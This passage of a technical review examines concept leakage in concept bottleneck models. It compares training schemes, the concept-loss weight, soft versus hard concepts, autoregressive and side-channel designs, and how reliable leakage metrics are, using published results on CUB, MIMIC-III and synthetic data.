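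Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the models more directly by changing the images. They define a concept's local region as a minimal set of features that fully determines the concept, such as the pixels that show the tail. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect its prediction of the concept. On CUB, blacking out the body part a concept refers to changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, while blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. With the tail covered, a model could still predict the tail's colour, apparently from the body or head. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also reports models that predict a bird's bill length without needing to see the bill.

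One of Raman and colleagues' measures, "locality leakage", is the largest change in a concept's prediction that can result from altering only the features outside the concept's local region. They say this is not the same phenomenon as concept leakage, and their experiments support the distinction. On synthetic images of independent triangles and squares, locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every encoder and above 0.9 for the deepest ones. When they compared locality leakage with the OIS on images with two shapes, the OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth. Adding a direct connection from the input to the label, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy for concept leakage, did not improve locality.

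Leakage and reliance on the wrong part of the input can occur separately. Suppose leg colour always matches wing colour in a data set. An encoder that predicts "black legs" from the wings alone, and outputs exactly 0 or 1, is always right and leaks nothing. An encoder that uses only the legs can still leak if its probability varies with their exact shade and the shade differs between species.

The way people label the data seems to explain much of the locality problem. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained models on images of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, most concepts had 70 to 80% of their positive relevance (the evidence in favour of the concept) on the correct card. In another version, every image of a class showed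 the same three cards, so the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together. The saliency maps for most concepts then no longer picked out the correct card. Raman and colleagues also found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made each prediction less sensitive to changes in the other concepts. CUB labels concepts by species, so it resembles the version with fixed combinations, and an encoder can learn "leg color" from anything that identifies the species.

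## Which training and design choices make a model leak more?

Leaked information can change an answer only if the encoder includes it in the predicted concepts and the head responds to it. The three training schemes differ in how far they train each part to do this.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

An independent head never receives values such as 0.80 or 0.90 during training, so it cannot learn to use the difference between them. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore uses an independently trained model as a baseline with minimal leakage. A sequential head can learn any pattern in the encoder's predictions that helps predict the label, even an accidental one. Joint training also rewards the encoder for adding such patterns.

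Independent and sequential training produce the same encoder, because both train it on the concepts alone. The definitions of leakage in the previous section depend only on the predicted concepts, so if both models pass continuous values to their heads, they leak equally by those definitions. The models differ only in how their heads use the leaked information. An independent head receives probabilities at test time and may respond differently to 0.80 and 0.90, so leakage can still affect its predictions, but training has not tuned that response to the task.

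The table compares the schemes on the knee x-rays and on CUB. The knee figures, from Margeloiu and colleagues, are root mean square errors, and the one-sign column is an average over the ten clinical signs. The CUB figures are from Koh and colleagues.

| Training | What the head can learn to use | Knee error, one sign | Knee error, ten signs | Species misnamed on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values only | 0.68 | 0.44 | 24.0% |
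| Sequential | Whatever the predictions happen to contain | 0.64 | 0.42 | 24.3% |
| Joint | The same, plus whatever the encoder adds for the task | 0.47 | 0.42 | 19.9% |
| Head trained and tested on true concepts | True concept values only | 0.69 | 0.16 | |

With one sign, independent training does about as well as the true values. Sequential training lowers the error by another 0.04. The encoder is the same, so the improvement must come from the head, but leakage may not explain all of it. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that an independent head trains on true concepts but then has to work with noisy predictions. A sequential head can learn to allow for the noise, for example by giving less weight to a sign that the encoder often gets wrong. The error drops much further, to 0.47, only when the task can change the encoder.

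On CUB, sequential training is no more accurate than independent training, while joint training has a bird classification error about 4 percentage points lower. Leakage again may not be the whole explanation, because the joint encoder also made slightly fewer concept errors (3.1% against 3.4%).

### Is joint training the cause?

Besides blaming joint training, Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that provides all the intended benefits of a concept bottleneck. Their results gave some reason to doubt sequential models too. They measured how strongly each species prediction on CUB depended on each concept, and compared the pattern with that of a head using true concepts, which represents the intended use. The R² between the patterns, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one, so the sequential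 head was closer to the intended use but still far from it.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed in tests on digits that sequential models leak. In Park's test with shuffled concept labels, the model that kept its accuracy also had a head trained after the concept layer.

It is less clear how much sequential models leak. Parisini and colleagues write that leakage in sequential models is similar to that in joint models, citing Mahinpei and colleagues, whose experiments did not compare the two schemes on the same data. In the knee results, which do allow that comparison, the sequential model gained far less from predicted signs than the joint model.

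The belief that sequential training prevents leakage has persisted. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* describes sequential training as a way to mitigate leakage, which is reasonable if it means a reduction. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) goes further and calls it a "zero-leakage protocol". That paper trains several heads on nested subsets of the CUB attributes. With sequential training, accuracy was 72.09% using 16 attributes and 73.75% using all 112. The paper explains this small gap mainly by a good choice of the 16, but leakage could also explain it if the heads receive continuous predictions. Training a head on the true values of the same 16 attributes would help separate the two explanations.

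### Weak concept supervision

In joint training, the concept supervision weight λ sets how heavily the encoder is penalized for distorting a concept to help predict the label. Parisini and colleagues measured its effect on five data sets. Three were synthetic: 3dshapes, dSprites (a similar set of simple shapes), and a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number data in which the numbers are correlated. The others were CUB and HAM10K, here 6,498 images of skin lesions with 18 visual features as concepts. They trained each kind of model five times at low, intermediate and high λ. They counted one kind as leakier than another only if CTL (extra information about the label) and ICL (extra information shared between concepts) were both clearly higher, or if one was clearly higher and the other about the same.

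Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. Passive leakage explains the remaining leakage, because a larger λ removes only the reward for adding information about the label.

At λ of about 10 and above, leakage sometimes rose again, most clearly in soft models on 3dshapes. Training also became less reliable. On the three-number data, only three runs in five passed 90% task accuracy at each λ of 10, 20 and 50. Parisini and colleagues suggest that the concept loss then dominates and the model learns the task poorly. This explains the lower accuracy better than the extra leakage, because in theory a very large λ should give almost the same encoder as sequential training.

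Makonnen and colleagues also found that leakage fell as λ rose, using the conditional definition of leakage. They trained joint models with soft concepts on 10,000 synthetic examples with 1,000 input features, of which only 160 influenced the true concepts. The trend held for every number of concepts they tried. They call the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that the effect of λ does not depend on the definition of leakage.

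Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested λ by training five joint models with linear heads on images of coloured shapes, then connecting each encoder to the heads of the other four. If every encoder's "red" means red, any head should work with any encoder. The task had five classes, so random guessing would give about 20% accuracy.

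| λ | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another model's head | Concept accuracy | Head's accuracy on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

At low λ, each encoder and its head had learned a code specific to that pair. This was visible in the models' concept accuracy, though not in their task accuracy. They got fewer than 60% of the concepts right, which is the score a model would get by answering "no" to everything, since exactly four of the ten concepts are true of each image. On 3dshapes, by contrast, Parisini and colleagues' model with λ at 0.01 had perfect concept accuracy and still leaked heavily. The same λ can therefore have very different effects on two data sets, and papers also differ in how they define the loss.

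On CUB with λ at 1, exchanging heads reduced accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. This is good evidence against private codes but weaker evidence against leakage in general, because all the encoders started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same photographs. They may leak in similar ways, in which case a head could use another encoder's leaked information almost as well as its own encoder's.

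*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares concepts within jointly trained models and finds that those the encoder detected badly had higher CTL than those it detected moderately or very well. Concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL. These are correlations, so they do not show that better detection would reduce leakage.

### Probabilities, logits and vectors

Parisini and colleagues also compared joint models that use soft concepts with those that use logit concepts. Both leaked heavily when λ was low. Raising λ reduced leakage less in the logit models, and their leakage levelled off at a higher value on every data set. The researchers' explanation is that a yes-or-no concept needs very little capacity, and the model uses any spare capacity to store information about the task.

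Logits can leak label information with little effect on the concept loss. Suppose an encoder gives the concept "black wing" a logit of 5 for every black-winged species except one, which gets 8. The concept loss is below 0.01 at both values, but a linear head that takes logits as input receives a difference of 3. If the head takes probabilities instead, the same change is only from 0.9933 to 0.9997, and the head would need a weight about 470 times as large to respond as strongly.

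Using logits or probabilities for the concepts affects leakage by changing what the encoder learns. Converting a finished model's logits to probabilities would not reduce its leakage. Some of the measured difference in leakage between the two could also come from the estimation method, which relies on distances between data points, because the sigmoid changes those distances.

Representing concepts as vectors leaves even more room for leakage. In a concept embedding model (CEM), the concept loss applies only to the probability that mixes the "present" and "absent" vectors, and nothing penalises other information in the vectors. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the species from different parts of a CEM. A classifier that used the vectors beat one that used the concept scores by 5.30 percentage points in one setting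 and 16.34 in a harder one. In *Measuring What Matters*, CTL was 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.108 for ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. Each CTL figure comes from one training run, so the difference between the CEM and ProbCBM may not be meaningful.

A larger λ does not prevent leakage in CEMs. Parisini and colleagues found that it removed leaked information from the probabilities but increased the information the vectors contained about other concepts. The head uses the vectors, so checking the probabilities for leakage reveals little about what the head relies on. CEMs can also leak because of how they learn to accept corrections. During training, the program sometimes replaces a predicted concept with its true value, which selects the vector for the correct state. As a result, the encoder can learn to store more information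 about the label in the correct vector than in the incorrect one. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and found it on CUB and the three-number data but not on the other three data sets.

### Missing concepts and spare units

In Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number experiment, a jointly trained model compensated almost completely for a missing concept, the sign of the third number. That sign is easy to find in the input because the input includes w + sin w for each number w, which always has the same sign as w.

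Accuracy shows the effect more clearly than the AUCs. A model given the true values of the two remaining concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues put this ceiling at about 83%, but their network reached 75%. The joint model exceeded 90% at every λ tested up to 0.1. At large λ, its accuracy fell well below that of an ordinary network.

They then added a third unit with no assigned concept, hoping it would encode the missing sign so that the other two units would not. The table gives the AUC for predicting each sign from the units. A pure unit should score 0.5 on another number's sign.

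| Model | Named unit, own sign | Named unit, another named sign | First two units, third sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three named concepts | 0.9995 or more | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| Two named concepts | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.64 and 0.66 | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| Two named concepts and a free unit | 0.9997 or more | 0.59 and 0.60 | 0.68 and 0.69 |

The free unit helped somewhat. The named units predicted their own concepts better, and their AUC for the missing concept dropped from about 0.75 to just under 0.70. They were still not pure, but the same was true of the units in the model with all three concepts.

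The free unit's AUC for the missing sign was 0.4 ± 0.4, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that the unit did not consistently align with the missing concept. This average is hard to interpret because an AUC of 0, where the unit ranks every example in reverse order, is as informative as an AUC of 1. Training gives a free unit no reason to prefer one direction. If the ± 0.4 is a standard deviation, many runs must have been near 0 or 1, so the unit may often have learned the missing sign in one direction or the other. Even so, a user could not tell from the unit alone what it represented in a given run, and in some runs it also contained information about the named concepts.

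Parisini and colleagues tested missing concepts more broadly, removing one of the three signs, two of the five dSprites concepts, two of the six 3dshapes concepts, 90 of the 112 CUB attributes and 8 of the 18 skin features. Heads trained on the true values of the remaining concepts lost between 16 and 35 percentage points of accuracy. They also trained soft joint models at three levels of λ on each data set, and 14 of these 15 kinds of model leaked more than their counterparts with all the concepts. At low λ, the models leaked enough to keep their task accuracy almost unchanged. At high λ, they lost accuracy, and most still leaked more than models with all the concepts. When important concepts are missing, λ therefore mainly affects how much the model leaks and how much accuracy it loses instead.

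### Heads that are too simple

A model can also leak because its head cannot express the rule that connects the concepts to the label. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head adds up the weighted concepts and compares the total with a threshold, and with true values it can get at most three of the four combinations right. A jointly trained encoder can get around this limit by distorting the concepts:

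| Concepts present | Predicted concept 1 | Predicted concept 2 | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Negative |
| First only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 | Positive |
| Second only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 | Positive |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Negative |

Every predicted concept value is on the correct side of 0.5, and a head that predicts "positive" when the sum exceeds 1.3 is always right. The encoder computes the part of the rule that the head could not. Under the conditional definition, there is no leakage, because the true concepts determine the label. Under CTL, leakage is at its maximum, because either predicted value alone determines the label, while neither true concept alone carries any information about it.

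Parisini and colleagues tested whether joint models leak more when a linear head cannot fit the labelling rules. They added terms to the rules for their three synthetic data sets that were meant to be too complex for a linear head. A linear head trained on true concepts was 100% accurate under the original rules, but its accuracy fell to 69% on the three-number data, 81% on dSprites and 86% on 3dshapes under the new ones. Joint models with linear heads then leaked more in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ, the weight on the concept loss, was generally not enough to prevent it.

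The three-number data set, on which three of the nine comparisons depend, is weaker evidence than it looks. As printed, its new rule makes the label positive when the third sign and at least one of the others are positive. A linear head can express this rule exactly by giving the third sign twice the weight of each other sign. The 69% must therefore have another cause, perhaps a difference between the printed rule and the one in the code.

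The result still matters for interpretability, because people often choose a linear head so that they can read its weights. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as the head on CUB. That choice seems safe, since Parisini and colleagues found that a linear head trained on true concepts is almost perfect on both CUB and HAM10K. For a new task, they recommend training several heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one, before building the full model. If only the more flexible heads do well, the linear head is too simple. If none does, the concept set is probably incomplete.

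Skipping this check can leave a model with readable weights but misleading concepts. In the example above, both concepts have the same positive weight, so each seems to be evidence for a positive label, but the answer is negative when both are present.

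## Do hard concepts stop leakage, and at what price?

Hard concepts remove the encoder's confidence from the head's input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* calls this an "ad-hoc Information Bottleneck", a limit on information that the designer imposes by hand. The limit blocks the small differences behind most of the leaks described so far, but it can also discard information the model could properly use. How much it discards depends on how the designer makes the concepts hard.

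### Rounding, sampling and averaging

The simplest way to make concepts hard is to round each probability at 0.5. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding groups of inputs on which a model fails, trains the head on predictions rounded this way. Another way is to sample each concept, so that one with a probability of 0.6 becomes 1 in 60% of draws and 0 in the rest. With a single draw, the answer would vary from run to run, so Havasi and colleagues draw many complete lists of concepts, pass each list to the head, and average the head's predictions.

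Suppose a head trained on true concepts gives "raven" a probability of 0.9 if the wings are black and 0.1 if they are not. The encoder gives black wings a probability of 0.6 in a blurred photograph and 0.95 in a sharp one. If the model rounds these probabilities, it gives "raven" 0.9 for both photographs. If it instead averages the head's outputs, weighted by the encoder's probabilities, it gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 for the blurred photograph and 0.86 for the sharp one. Averaging therefore preserves the encoder's uncertainty, even though the head receives only zeros and ones.

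In general, the averaged prediction is

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | c)

where the sum runs over every possible list of concepts. With 112 concepts there are 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, such lists, so Havasi and colleagues approximate the sum with 200 samples.

Averaging can lose the correlations between concepts if the model draws each concept separately. Suppose the wings in another photograph are either red or black, and the encoder gives each colour a probability of 0.5. A quarter of the model's lists will then contain both colours, and a quarter will contain neither. No such birds exist, and the head has not been trained on them. A soft head trained on the encoder's predictions can learn that two values of 0.5 mean "one or the other".

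### Predicting concepts one after another

Havasi and colleagues addressed this with an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order. The model computes the probability of the first concept from the photograph and draws a 0 or 1. For each later concept, it computes the probability from the photograph and all the earlier draws, then draws again. The head receives the finished list, and the model repeats the process 200 times and averages the results. In the example, once the model has drawn "red wings", the probability of "black wings" falls to almost zero, so the model almost never draws the impossible combinations.

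Training needs no sampling, because the true values of the earlier concepts are available. The model maximises

log p(c | x) = Σ_k log p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1})

with a small two-layer network for each concept. On CUB, each of these networks receives the output of a large image network together with the earlier concepts.

Interventions are harder, because a person may correct a concept after the model has already drawn the ones before it. The model therefore keeps the corrected concepts fixed, draws the others as usual, and weights each resulting list by the product of the probabilities it assigned to the person's values, given the draws before them. If a birdwatcher reports black wings and "red wings" comes first in the order, half of the lists still begin with red wings. In those lists the model gives black wings a probability near zero, so their weight is also near zero and they hardly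 affect the average, which means the correction also changes the earlier concept.

Park lists two drawbacks. Training and prediction have to go through the concepts one at a time, and the weighting only approximates the correct update. Later models, including Park's and those in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), represent the correlations in other ways.

### The comparison of 2022

Havasi and colleagues tested these models on two tasks. The first used MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The models used 13 measurements to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs move away from normal. The 22 concepts included "mild fever", which adds 1 point to the score, and "severe hypotension" (very low blood pressure), which adds 3. The records had no concept labels, so the researchers defined synthetic ones. The data covered 796,250 time steps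 from 17,289 patients, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The second task used CUB with the usual 112 attributes.

In the table, concept accuracy is the percentage of examples for which a model got every concept right at once.

| Model | MIMIC-III concepts | MIMIC-III label | CUB concepts | CUB label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
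| Soft, sequential | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The soft joint model with λ at 0.01 named the species correctly in 82.1% of the CUB photographs but got all the concepts right in only 0.1%. The second measure is strict, since a model that got each of the 112 concepts right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would also score about 0.1%. Still, the same design with λ at 0.1 got all the concepts right in 47.9% of the photographs, so the weaker supervision clearly reduced concept accuracy, with little loss of label accuracy.

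On CUB, the soft models had a linear head and trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training data), while the hard model had a head with a hidden layer of 200 units and trained for 150 epochs. The independent soft model and the hard model train their encoders on the same objective, so leakage cannot explain why the soft model got all the concepts right in 48.1% of photographs and the hard model in 68.0%. The hard model's longer training is a likelier reason. On MIMIC-III, where both trained for 20 epochs, their concept accuracy was identical.

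That makes MIMIC-III the cleaner test, because there the independent soft model and the hard model differ mainly in how the probabilities enter the head. The hard model, which averages over samples, reached 46.6% label accuracy. The independent soft model, which passes the probabilities directly to a head trained on zeros and ones, reached 45.9%. Training the head on the probabilities raised this to 47.6%, and joint training raised it to 48.0%. The autoregressive model did best, at 48.5%, even though its head was trained only on true concepts. On this task, better concept prediction more than made up for the accuracy that soft models gained from training on their own predictions.

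Havasi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the ordinary hard model and the best soft ones to the encoder, which predicts each concept separately. Missing concepts cannot explain the gap because both concept sets are complete. On CUB, the autoregressive model reduced the gap from 3.2 to 1.0 percentage points.

The models differed more clearly when the researchers intervened by replacing groups of predicted concepts with their true values. The label accuracy of the sequential and joint soft models fell quickly, and these models still made mistakes when every concept was correct. The independent soft model and both hard models improved, and the autoregressive model did best on both tasks.

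The improvement took more computing time. Multiplying the reported time per epoch by the number of epochs gives these approximate training times on one V100 graphics processor:

| Model | MIMIC-III | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 8 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Hard | 9 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Hard, autoregressive | 58 minutes | 4 hours 37 minutes |
| Hard, autoregressive, with side channel | 2 hours 34 minutes | 4 hours 53 minutes |

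The extra training time per epoch is proportionally much larger on MIMIC-III because the rest of that model is small. On CUB, the image network already takes most of the time, and much of the increase in total training time comes from training for more epochs.

### A side channel for what the concepts miss

An autoregressive encoder cannot help when the concepts lack information about the label. For this case, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, 20 for MIMIC-III and 100 for CUB. The head receives the named concepts c and the unnamed values z, and training maximises

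log p(c | x) + log E[ p(y | c, z) ]

where E is the average over values of z drawn from the encoder's probabilities. The first term trains the named concepts on their labels alone. In the second term the head receives their true values, so the task gives the model no reason to distort its named predictions. Any information the head needs beyond the named concepts has to pass through z.

A user can also switch the side channel off. A small additional network learns to estimate z from the named concepts, and the model uses these estimates instead of the values it would compute from the photograph, so the prediction again depends only on the named concepts.

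Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concept groups. With the side channel on, the autoregressive model was about as accurate as the soft joint model with λ = 1. With it off, accuracy matched that of an autoregressive model trained without one. They conclude that the side channel holds exactly the information that leaks in the soft model. The similar accuracy shows that a model can make up for missing concepts without encoding extra information in the named ones, but it doesn't prove that the information is the same.

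The drawback is that nobody knows what the unnamed units mean. Eight yes-or-no units are enough to tell 200 species apart, so 100 of them could in principle replace the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had worried that such a channel would make interventions useless. Havasi and colleagues found no sign of this on MIMIC-III, where the intervention curves matched those of a model trained on all the concepts. On CUB, interventions were less effective when the model had trained with only one or two concept groups, but this gap soon closed as the number of groups grew.

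The side channel also provides a way to estimate how complete a concept set is. The completeness score is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts contain. It equals 1 when the input adds nothing to the concepts, and 0 when the concepts contain no information about the label. In the three-number experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, two concepts supply half of the label's 1 bit, so C would be 0.5.

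Havasi and colleagues estimate the score by comparing how well the model predicts the label with the side channel on and off. The estimate therefore counts only information the side channel has learned, so a badly trained side channel can make a concept set look more complete than it is.

On CUB, the score reached 1 before the accuracy of a head given true concepts peaked. This can happen because a true concept may describe something the photograph does not show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Adding that concept helps a head that receives its true value, but it does not add any information from the photograph that the other concepts were missing.

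### Are hard concepts leak-proof?

Parisini and colleagues write that "by definition no leakage can be present in hard CBMs", meaning independently trained models with binary concepts. They argue that the encoder learns without the task and that converting concepts to 0 or 1 removes any excess information. In their tests, neither of their leakage scores, CTL and ICL, was ever significantly above zero for hard models. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, suspect that leakage may always be a problem "regardless of the form of concept representation". Makonnen and colleagues cite them for the claim that hard concepts leak too, though less.

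The evidence from Mahinpei and colleagues is an experiment with random concepts, in which even the hard ones did better than chance. The hard values appear to be the concept labels themselves rather than an encoder's predictions. If so, the predicted and true values are the same, and leakage is zero under Makonnen and colleagues' conditional definition, as well as under CTL and ICL. The problem would then be the choice of concepts rather than the predictions.

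Hard predictions can still leak through their errors. Suppose again that species A and B are equally common, both have black wings, and no other concept separates them. An encoder recognises the black wings of every A but misses them on one B in five, perhaps because B often sits with its wings in shadow. The true concept is 1 for all these birds, so a prediction of 0 reveals that the bird is a B. The conditional leakage I(y; ĉ | c) is about 0.11 bit, even though every prediction is 0 or 1 and the encoder was trained only on concept labels.

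Whether this matters depends on how the head is trained. If it is trained on true concepts, its training data contains no B without black wings, so a missed black wing is likely to make it predict another species rather than help it identify B. A head trained on the rounded predictions can learn that a missing black wing points to B, which raises its accuracy on these two species from 50% to 60%. *CB-SLICE* trains its heads this way, citing Mahinpei and colleagues for the claim that hard concepts reduce leakage. Hard concepts do reduce it, but the head can still learn to use the encoder's mistakes.

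Joint training can make this worse by rewarding concept errors that help predict the label. The encoder could report "no black wings" for every B, which would leak a full bit. But it would then get the concept wrong for half of these birds, and a check of concept accuracy could reveal this. In the earlier example, a soft model leaked the same bit without any concept errors. The advantage of rounding is that information can leak through a rounded concept only if some of its values are wrong.

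Hard concepts also limit leakage, because I(y; ĉ | c) cannot exceed H(ĉ | c), the uncertainty about the predictions that remains once the true concepts are known. If an encoder makes no errors, this uncertainty is zero. With 22 concepts and an error rate of 3%, it is at most about 4.3 bits, which is still enough in principle to separate many species. Real errors are unlikely to carry that much information about the species unless training rewards it.

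Averaging over samples can still leak information, because the final output depends on the encoder's exact probabilities. In the earlier example, x lies between −2 and 2, the concept is "x is positive" and the label is "x exceeds 1". An independently trained head learns to output 0 for the first concept value and 0.5 for the second, so the averaged output is 0.5 · σ(x). This never reaches 0.5, so the prediction is always "no" and accuracy stays at 75%, the best possible with the true concept. Yet the output rises steadily with x, so ranking the inputs by it orders them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, against 0.83 for the true concept. If the label is instead "x lies between −1 and 1", the head outputs 0.5 for both concept values, the average is always 0.5, and nothing leaks. With a single concept, the averaged output varies linearly with the concept's probability, so an independent head cannot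 single out the middle probabilities as a soft head can.

The table sets out what follows for each kind of hard model.

| What the head learns from | What it receives at test time | Where extra information can be | Can the head learn to exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | Rounded predictions | In the concept errors | No |
| True values | Sampled lists, with averaging | In the errors and in how often each concept is 1 | No, though it can still shift the output |
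| Rounded predictions from a fixed encoder | Rounded predictions | In the concept errors | Yes |
| Rounded or sampled predictions, in joint training | The same kind of values | As above, and the encoder can add more | Yes |

Parisini and colleagues are therefore right that an independently trained head cannot learn to exploit leaked information. Their stronger claim, that no leaked information can be present, is strictly true only if errors in the predictions don't depend on the label. Their near-zero scores suggest that such errors matter little in practice, but CTL could miss some of them because it measures only the net gain in information, and an error usually also destroys information about the concept.

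They also accept that the guarantee does not cover every model with sampled concepts. If the encoder trains jointly or sequentially with the head and no threshold applies, they expect the samples to contain information about the task. Park trained hard models jointly through samples, and the results fit this expectation, though the effect is small. In the shuffled-label test on CIFAR-100, the ordinary hard model fell to chance (1%), but the model from *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, whose samples are correlated, reached 5.0%. Concept supervision was strong in these experiments, because Park's concept loss sums over 892 concepts on that data set and the search over λ started at 0.1. Models with weaker supervision might leak more.

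### The accuracy gap in recent comparisons

Park's comparison on the original, unshuffled labels is fairer than the 2022 one because the soft and hard models share the same encoder design and linear head, and Park tuned both over the same range of λ. *CBM-Bench* covers more difficult concept sets. Its hard models are the autoregressive model and two versions of the stochastic one, and its soft models include an ordinary CBM and a CEM.

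| Comparison | Data set | Hard, label accuracy | Soft, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | CUB | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Park | CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Park | CIFAR-100 | 38.0% | 39.3% |
| *CBM-Bench* | CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| *CBM-Bench* | Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% |
| *CBM-Bench* | PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% |

On CUB, the gap has nearly closed, and the hard models in *CBM-Bench* also match an ordinary image network, which scores 73%. Park's gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are about one percentage point. Since Park trained the hard models jointly, their heads could have learned to use some leaked information, so the gaps may be slightly larger for a strictly independent hard model.

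Hard models have very low accuracy on PartImageNet, mostly because its concepts do not distinguish the classes well. The data set has 40 concepts, all of them object parts, for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. A model that receives the true concepts reaches only about 12% accuracy. The hard models score 2 to 3 points below that, while the soft models score about 60 points above it. Most of the soft models' gain must come from information that the true concepts do not contain. Parisini and colleagues describe the same trade-off for incomplete concept sets in general, where a hard model loses accuracy and a soft model leaks.

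The Pascal-Part results are harder to interpret. The data set has four times as many concepts as classes, yet the hard models trail the soft ones by 10 to 31 points. *CBM-Bench* does not report how well a model would do with the true concepts, so missing information could again explain part of the gap. But the three hard models differ from one another by up to 18 points, even though they all get 96 or 97% of concept values right. This suggests that some of them are difficult to train, which *CBM-Bench* also notes about hard models in general. On all three data sets, the hard models had almost no leakage as measured by CTL, and each of their predicted concepts matched a single true concept more distinctly than in the soft models.

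Recent findings on interventions are more mixed than those of Havasi and colleagues. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* points out that a hard model cannot soften the effect of a wrong concept, so it needs enough corrections to recover, but each correction gives an independently trained head the kind of input it learned from. In Park's tests on CUB, correcting the five least certain concepts raised the hard model's accuracy from 67.3% to 76.8%. When Park removed 30% of the training concept labels, however, soft and hard models both averaged 95.9% accuracy over the whole series of corrections. The soft joint models of 2022 had deteriorated under the same kind of test, but Park's results show that soft concepts and joint training do not always make corrections harmful.

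## How is leakage measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Many of the comparisons above depend on leakage scores, which are all estimated from a limited number of examples. A score can be wrong even when its definition is sound, so it matters how researchers compute the scores and how well they have checked them.

### Pairs that accuracy cannot separate

Parisini and colleagues showed why accuracy cannot replace these scores. They picked three pairs of models that have almost the same accuracy but respond very differently to true concepts. One pair is the two 3dshapes models with perfect accuracy. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a head trained on true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives true concepts. A score of 0 means that the two heads are equally accurate, and a score of 0.674 means that the model's own head is 67 percentage points less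 accurate.

| Data set | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number data | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Three-number data | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

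In the first pair, the model with the worse intervention score is slightly more accurate on both the concepts and the task, so someone choosing by accuracy would pick the wrong one.

Concept AUC is a finer metric because it depends on how a model ranks its predictions, not only on whether they exceed 0.5. It separated a hard model from a soft one in the simple simulation with two concepts, but it doesn't separate the two 3dshapes models, which both have a concept AUC of 1.000. AUC compares examples that have a concept with examples that lack it, so differences within each group don't affect it. If the predicted probability of black wings is 0.80 or 0.90 for every black-winged bird and less than 0.5 for every other bird, the AUC is perfect, even if the head uses the difference between 0.80 and 0.90 to identify the species.

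### Probing one concept for another

The oracle impurity score (OIS) compares a table of AUCs for the predicted concepts, called the impurity matrix, with the same table for the true values. Each AUC between two different concepts comes from a probe, a small network trained to extract one piece of information from a representation. CUB's 112 attributes require 12,432 probes for a single model.

Suppose there are three independent concepts and the encoder always predicts them correctly, but unit 1 also carries some information about concept 2. The impurity matrix might look like this:

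| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unit 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

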